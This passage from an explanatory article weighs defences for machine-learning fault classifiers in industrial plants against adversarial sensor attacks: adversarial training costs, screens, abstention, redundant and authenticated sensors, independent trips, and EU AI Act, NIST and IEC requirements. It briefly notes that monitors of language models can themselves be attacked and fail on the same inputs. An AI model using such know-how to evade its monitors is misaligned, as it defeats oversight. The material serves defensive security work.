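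The two invented models both had 90% clean accuracy, but the undefended one raised false alarms on 10% of normal windows and missed 2.5% of faulty ones, while the defended one raised false alarms on 1.7% and missed 20%. Ignoring the cost of naming the wrong fault, if missing a faulty window costs less than about 47 false alarms, the defended model is cheaper in such a plant even without any attacks. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the defended model is almost six times as expensive as the undefended one.

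An operator should calculate the cost of classifier errors separately for each fault, based on how often the fault occurs, how often the classifier misses or misnames it, and what each error leads to. An error on a loss of cooling water might lead to an emergency shutdown, and one on a slow drift in the reaction kinetics to a week of poor product.

### Estimating the attacked share

When attacks are rare, the condition for buying the defence simplifies to q · A/c > 0.30, so the decision depends only on the product of the attacked share, q, and the cost ratio, A/c. An operator may not know either to within a factor of ten.

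A record without attacks gives little information about q. If attacks occur at random, ten years without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, if each attack lasted four days, the plant would be under attack for an average of 29 hours a year, just above the break-even point for A = 100c.

A plant's record of attacks may also be wrong, because an attack can look like a fault. *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested a method that learns to predict normal data and then classifies the prediction errors as normal operation, one of four attacks or one of four faults. It recognized very few of the attacks at one location. Its results improved as attacks became more severe, so a plant's count of recognized attacks will tend to miss the subtle ones, the kind adversarial training is meant to stop.

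When q is this uncertain, an operator can compare the worst regret of each choice, which is the most it could cost beyond what the better choice would have cost. Suppose q lies between zero and some upper limit. Regret is greatest at q = 0 for an operator who buys the defence, and at the upper limit for one who does not. Because the difference in expected cost is linear in q, buying has the smaller worst regret if the limit is more than twice the break-even share. For A = 100c and FGSM at 0.30, this requires a limit above 0.6%, or about 53 hours a year.

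### An attacker who reacts to the defence

The formula assumes that attacks are equally frequent whichever classifier the plant uses, but an attacker may know which one it uses and act accordingly. A defence that makes attacks less rewarding could also make them less frequent. With A = 100c and 0.2% of samples attacked, 1,000 samples cost 238c with the undefended TCN and 282c with the defended one. If the defence deterred every attack, the defended TCN would cost 230c, slightly less than the undefended one, even though 0.2% is below the break-even share.

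The attacker could also switch to a method that the defence doesn't cover. Replaying earlier normal readings would fool both networks, and the plant would have lost 13 points of clean accuracy without any benefit. An operator who suspects that attackers could replay data should fix that vulnerability before adopting adversarial training.

Robust accuracy is an average over all test windows, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can wait for a window on which the attack works. Attackers who want to cause damage would also choose the moment when a missed fault is most expensive, for example when the reactor is already close to its pressure limit, so the average cost of past faults would be a poor estimate of A.

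### Screening and purification

Some safeguards leave the classifier unchanged. A screen is meant to detect altered inputs, and a purifier is meant to restore them before they reach the classifier. *DFDAN* (2024) combines both in an auxiliary network for vibration signals. Two branches separate the features that an attack changes from those it doesn't, and if the network detects an attack, it reconstructs the signal using frequency information. According to the paper, this improves robustness while maintaining clean accuracy and doesn't depend on a particular type of attack.

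Screening windows first and purifying only those flagged could plausibly preserve clean accuracy, because most unaltered windows would skip the purifier. In the benchmark, an autoencoder in front of the unchanged TCN purified every window and reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 75%. If a screen sent only 5% of unaltered windows through the autoencoder, and these were no harder to classify than the rest, clean accuracy would be about 89%.

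If the screen also caught 80% of attacked windows, and the classifier got 60% of those right after purification, as the retrained version did under FGSM at 0.30, robust accuracy would be 54%. If all errors were equally serious, this defence would break even once attackers altered 3% of the samples, compared with 23% for adversarial training.

However, the attacker can try to fool the screen too. NIST warns that detectors which monitor language models can be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. The same could happen with a screen for sensor data, especially if it is another neural network trained on the same recordings. Every attacked window that gets past the screen reaches an undefended classifier, so the screen needs an adaptive test that attacks the screen and the classifier together.

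The screen's false alarms may do more harm than the lost accuracy. If the screen flags 5% of normal windows, it raises 24 false alarms a day, too many for a control room to check. If nobody checks the flags, the operator may never find out about an attack.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also refer a case to a person instead of answering. If a check costs h and an error costs c, a check is cheaper whenever the probability of an error is above h/c. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the classifier should answer only when its answer is at least 95% likely to be correct.

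Abstaining at low confidence works well if the classifier's probabilities are reliable, but an attack can make an undefended network assign a wrong answer a probability close to 1, so abstaining mainly protects against ordinary errors. A plant could instead run an undefended and a defended classifier side by side and ask a person when their outputs differ. An attacker would then have to find a single set of changes that makes both classifiers give the same wrong answer.

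The two TCNs have clean accuracies of 90% and 77%, so they must disagree on at least 13% of unaltered benchmark windows. At 13%, a plant would have 62 windows to check every day. The rate would probably be lower in a plant that mostly runs normally, but the disagreements would mostly be on the subtle faults, where a person may do no better than the classifiers.

### Redundant and authenticated sensors

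Several transmitters that measure the same quantity make it harder to falsify, and the plant can choose how many of them have to agree before an alarm sounds. In this invented example, each of three pressure transmitters wrongly reads high in 1% of normal readings and fails to read high in 1% of dangerous ones, independently of the others:

| Alarm sounds if | False alarms | Missed alarms | Transmitters needed to fake an alarm | Transmitters needed to hide danger |
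|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only transmitter reads high | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Any of three reads high | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three read high | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| All three read high | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of three transmitters to agree is better in every column than relying on a single transmitter. Accepting an alarm from any of the three is best against an attacker who wants to hide danger, but it triples the false alarms and lets one compromised transmitter stop production. The benefit of having three transmitters shrinks if they all send their data through the same network switch, because an attacker who controls the switch controls the data from all three.

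Authentication protects data on its way to the classifier. The transmitter attaches a code that it computes with a secret key, and the receiver rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. If the code also covers a timestamp or a counter, the receiver can reject replayed readings, which no detector in Blakely's study recognized. Authentication doesn't help if the attacker controls the transmitter itself or tampers with the machine. It also causes missing data when a key expires or a clock drifts, and the classifier has to cope with the gaps.

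### Alarms and trips that don't use the classifier

A limit alarm warns operators when a reading crosses a fixed value. A trip shuts the equipment down automatically, as in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant when reactor pressure gets too high. If the trip has its own pressure sensor, its own logic and no shared network, an attacker who fools the classifier can still cause a shutdown but will find it much harder to burst the reactor.

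An independent trip lowers A, the cost of an attacked error. If it cuts A from 100c to 10c, the break-even share for adversarial training rises from 0.3% to 2.9%. A plant with good independent protection can therefore keep a more accurate but less robust classifier.

Trips can't replace a classifier because they act late and don't identify the fault. A sticking valve may waste energy for months without pushing any reading past its limit. False trips also stop production, and an attacker with access to a trip's sensor could cause one.

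### When fault tolerance hides an attack

Safeguards can also work against each other. Control systems often suppress brief or minor anomalies to keep the plant running, which can remove the signs of an attack. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) tested this effect on Tennessee Eastman data with a recurrent network. Masking faults made operation more stable but significantly lowered recall, the share of attacks detected. The study also found that the features of faulty and attacked states overlap heavily, so the two would be hard to tell apart even without masking.

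A simple alarm rule can cause this loss. Suppose the system alerts the control room only when an anomaly lasts five readings in a row. With a reading every three minutes, the rule removes most alarms caused by momentary noise, but it delays every real alarm by 12 minutes and hides any attack that lasts four readings or fewer. If eight of 20 attacks in a test are that short, recall can't exceed 60%, however good the detector is.

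An operator can avoid part of this conflict by sending the unmasked readings to the attack detector and the masked ones to the controllers. The detector will then raise more alarms about harmless faults, and someone has to check those alarms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Technical measures must address attacks, including adversarial examples, "where appropriate", and providers may use redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article sets no minimum accuracy, attack budget or ratio between clean and robust accuracy.

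Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Robust accuracy under PGD is therefore mostly what the Act calls cybersecurity. They also read the Act as slightly stricter about accidents, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks.

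The Act leaves room for the kind of calculation above. Nolte and colleagues explain that the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that Article 9 calls for an appropriate balance between measures and allows some residual risk. They argue that the assessment has to cover each component of the system, not only the model, so independent sensors and fail-safe plans should count.

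Providers can choose their accuracy metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that this choice can make a model appear more robust. They describe a common measure of robustness, the difference between a model's accuracy on unaltered data and its accuracy on altered data. A classifier that always outputs "normal" would get a perfect score on this measure. An operator reading a provider's instructions should therefore look for both accuracies, the attack used and its budget.

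These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as pressure equipment. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

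Many fault classifiers may not count as high-risk. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Its recitals exclude systems that only optimize performance or improve efficiency. A classifier that only helps schedule maintenance would probably fall outside the definition, but one that operators rely on to prevent a tank from overflowing could fall within it.

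The regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. A bearing classifier sold as a safety component of a machine would then have to meet them.

Technical standards could eventually supply numbers. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Until the others are published, a provider can partly rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Meeting its requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers that part.

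### NIST and the industrial standards

The US agency's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary and sets no numerical balance either. It is meant to give other standards and practice guides a common language to build on. In a presentation, Vassilev states that an AI system can't have both maximum accuracy and maximum adversarial robustness, and that organizations have to accept trade-offs and set priorities for each use.

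The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, not by their adversarial robustness. For a function that rarely has to act, the lowest grade allows it to fail in fewer than one in ten cases, and the highest in fewer than one in 10,000.

The defended TCN misclassified 23% of unaltered windows. A wrong answer on one window doesn't necessarily mean the safety function has failed, since a fault lasts for many windows and a wrong fault name still raises an alarm. Even so, this error rate gives an operator little reason to replace a trip with such a classifier. The grades also describe failures with a measurable probability, which an attack timed for the worst moment doesn't have.

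IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial security, has four security levels based on the attacker's skills, resources and motivation, ranging from accidental misuse to a sophisticated attack with extensive resources. The levels don't translate into a perturbation budget or a robust accuracy, but they can help an operator choose a realistic test. If a plant expects an attacker with simple means, testing with a copied-model attack on a few sensors may be enough, but a plant that expects a well-resourced attacker should test against one who knows both the classifier and its defences.
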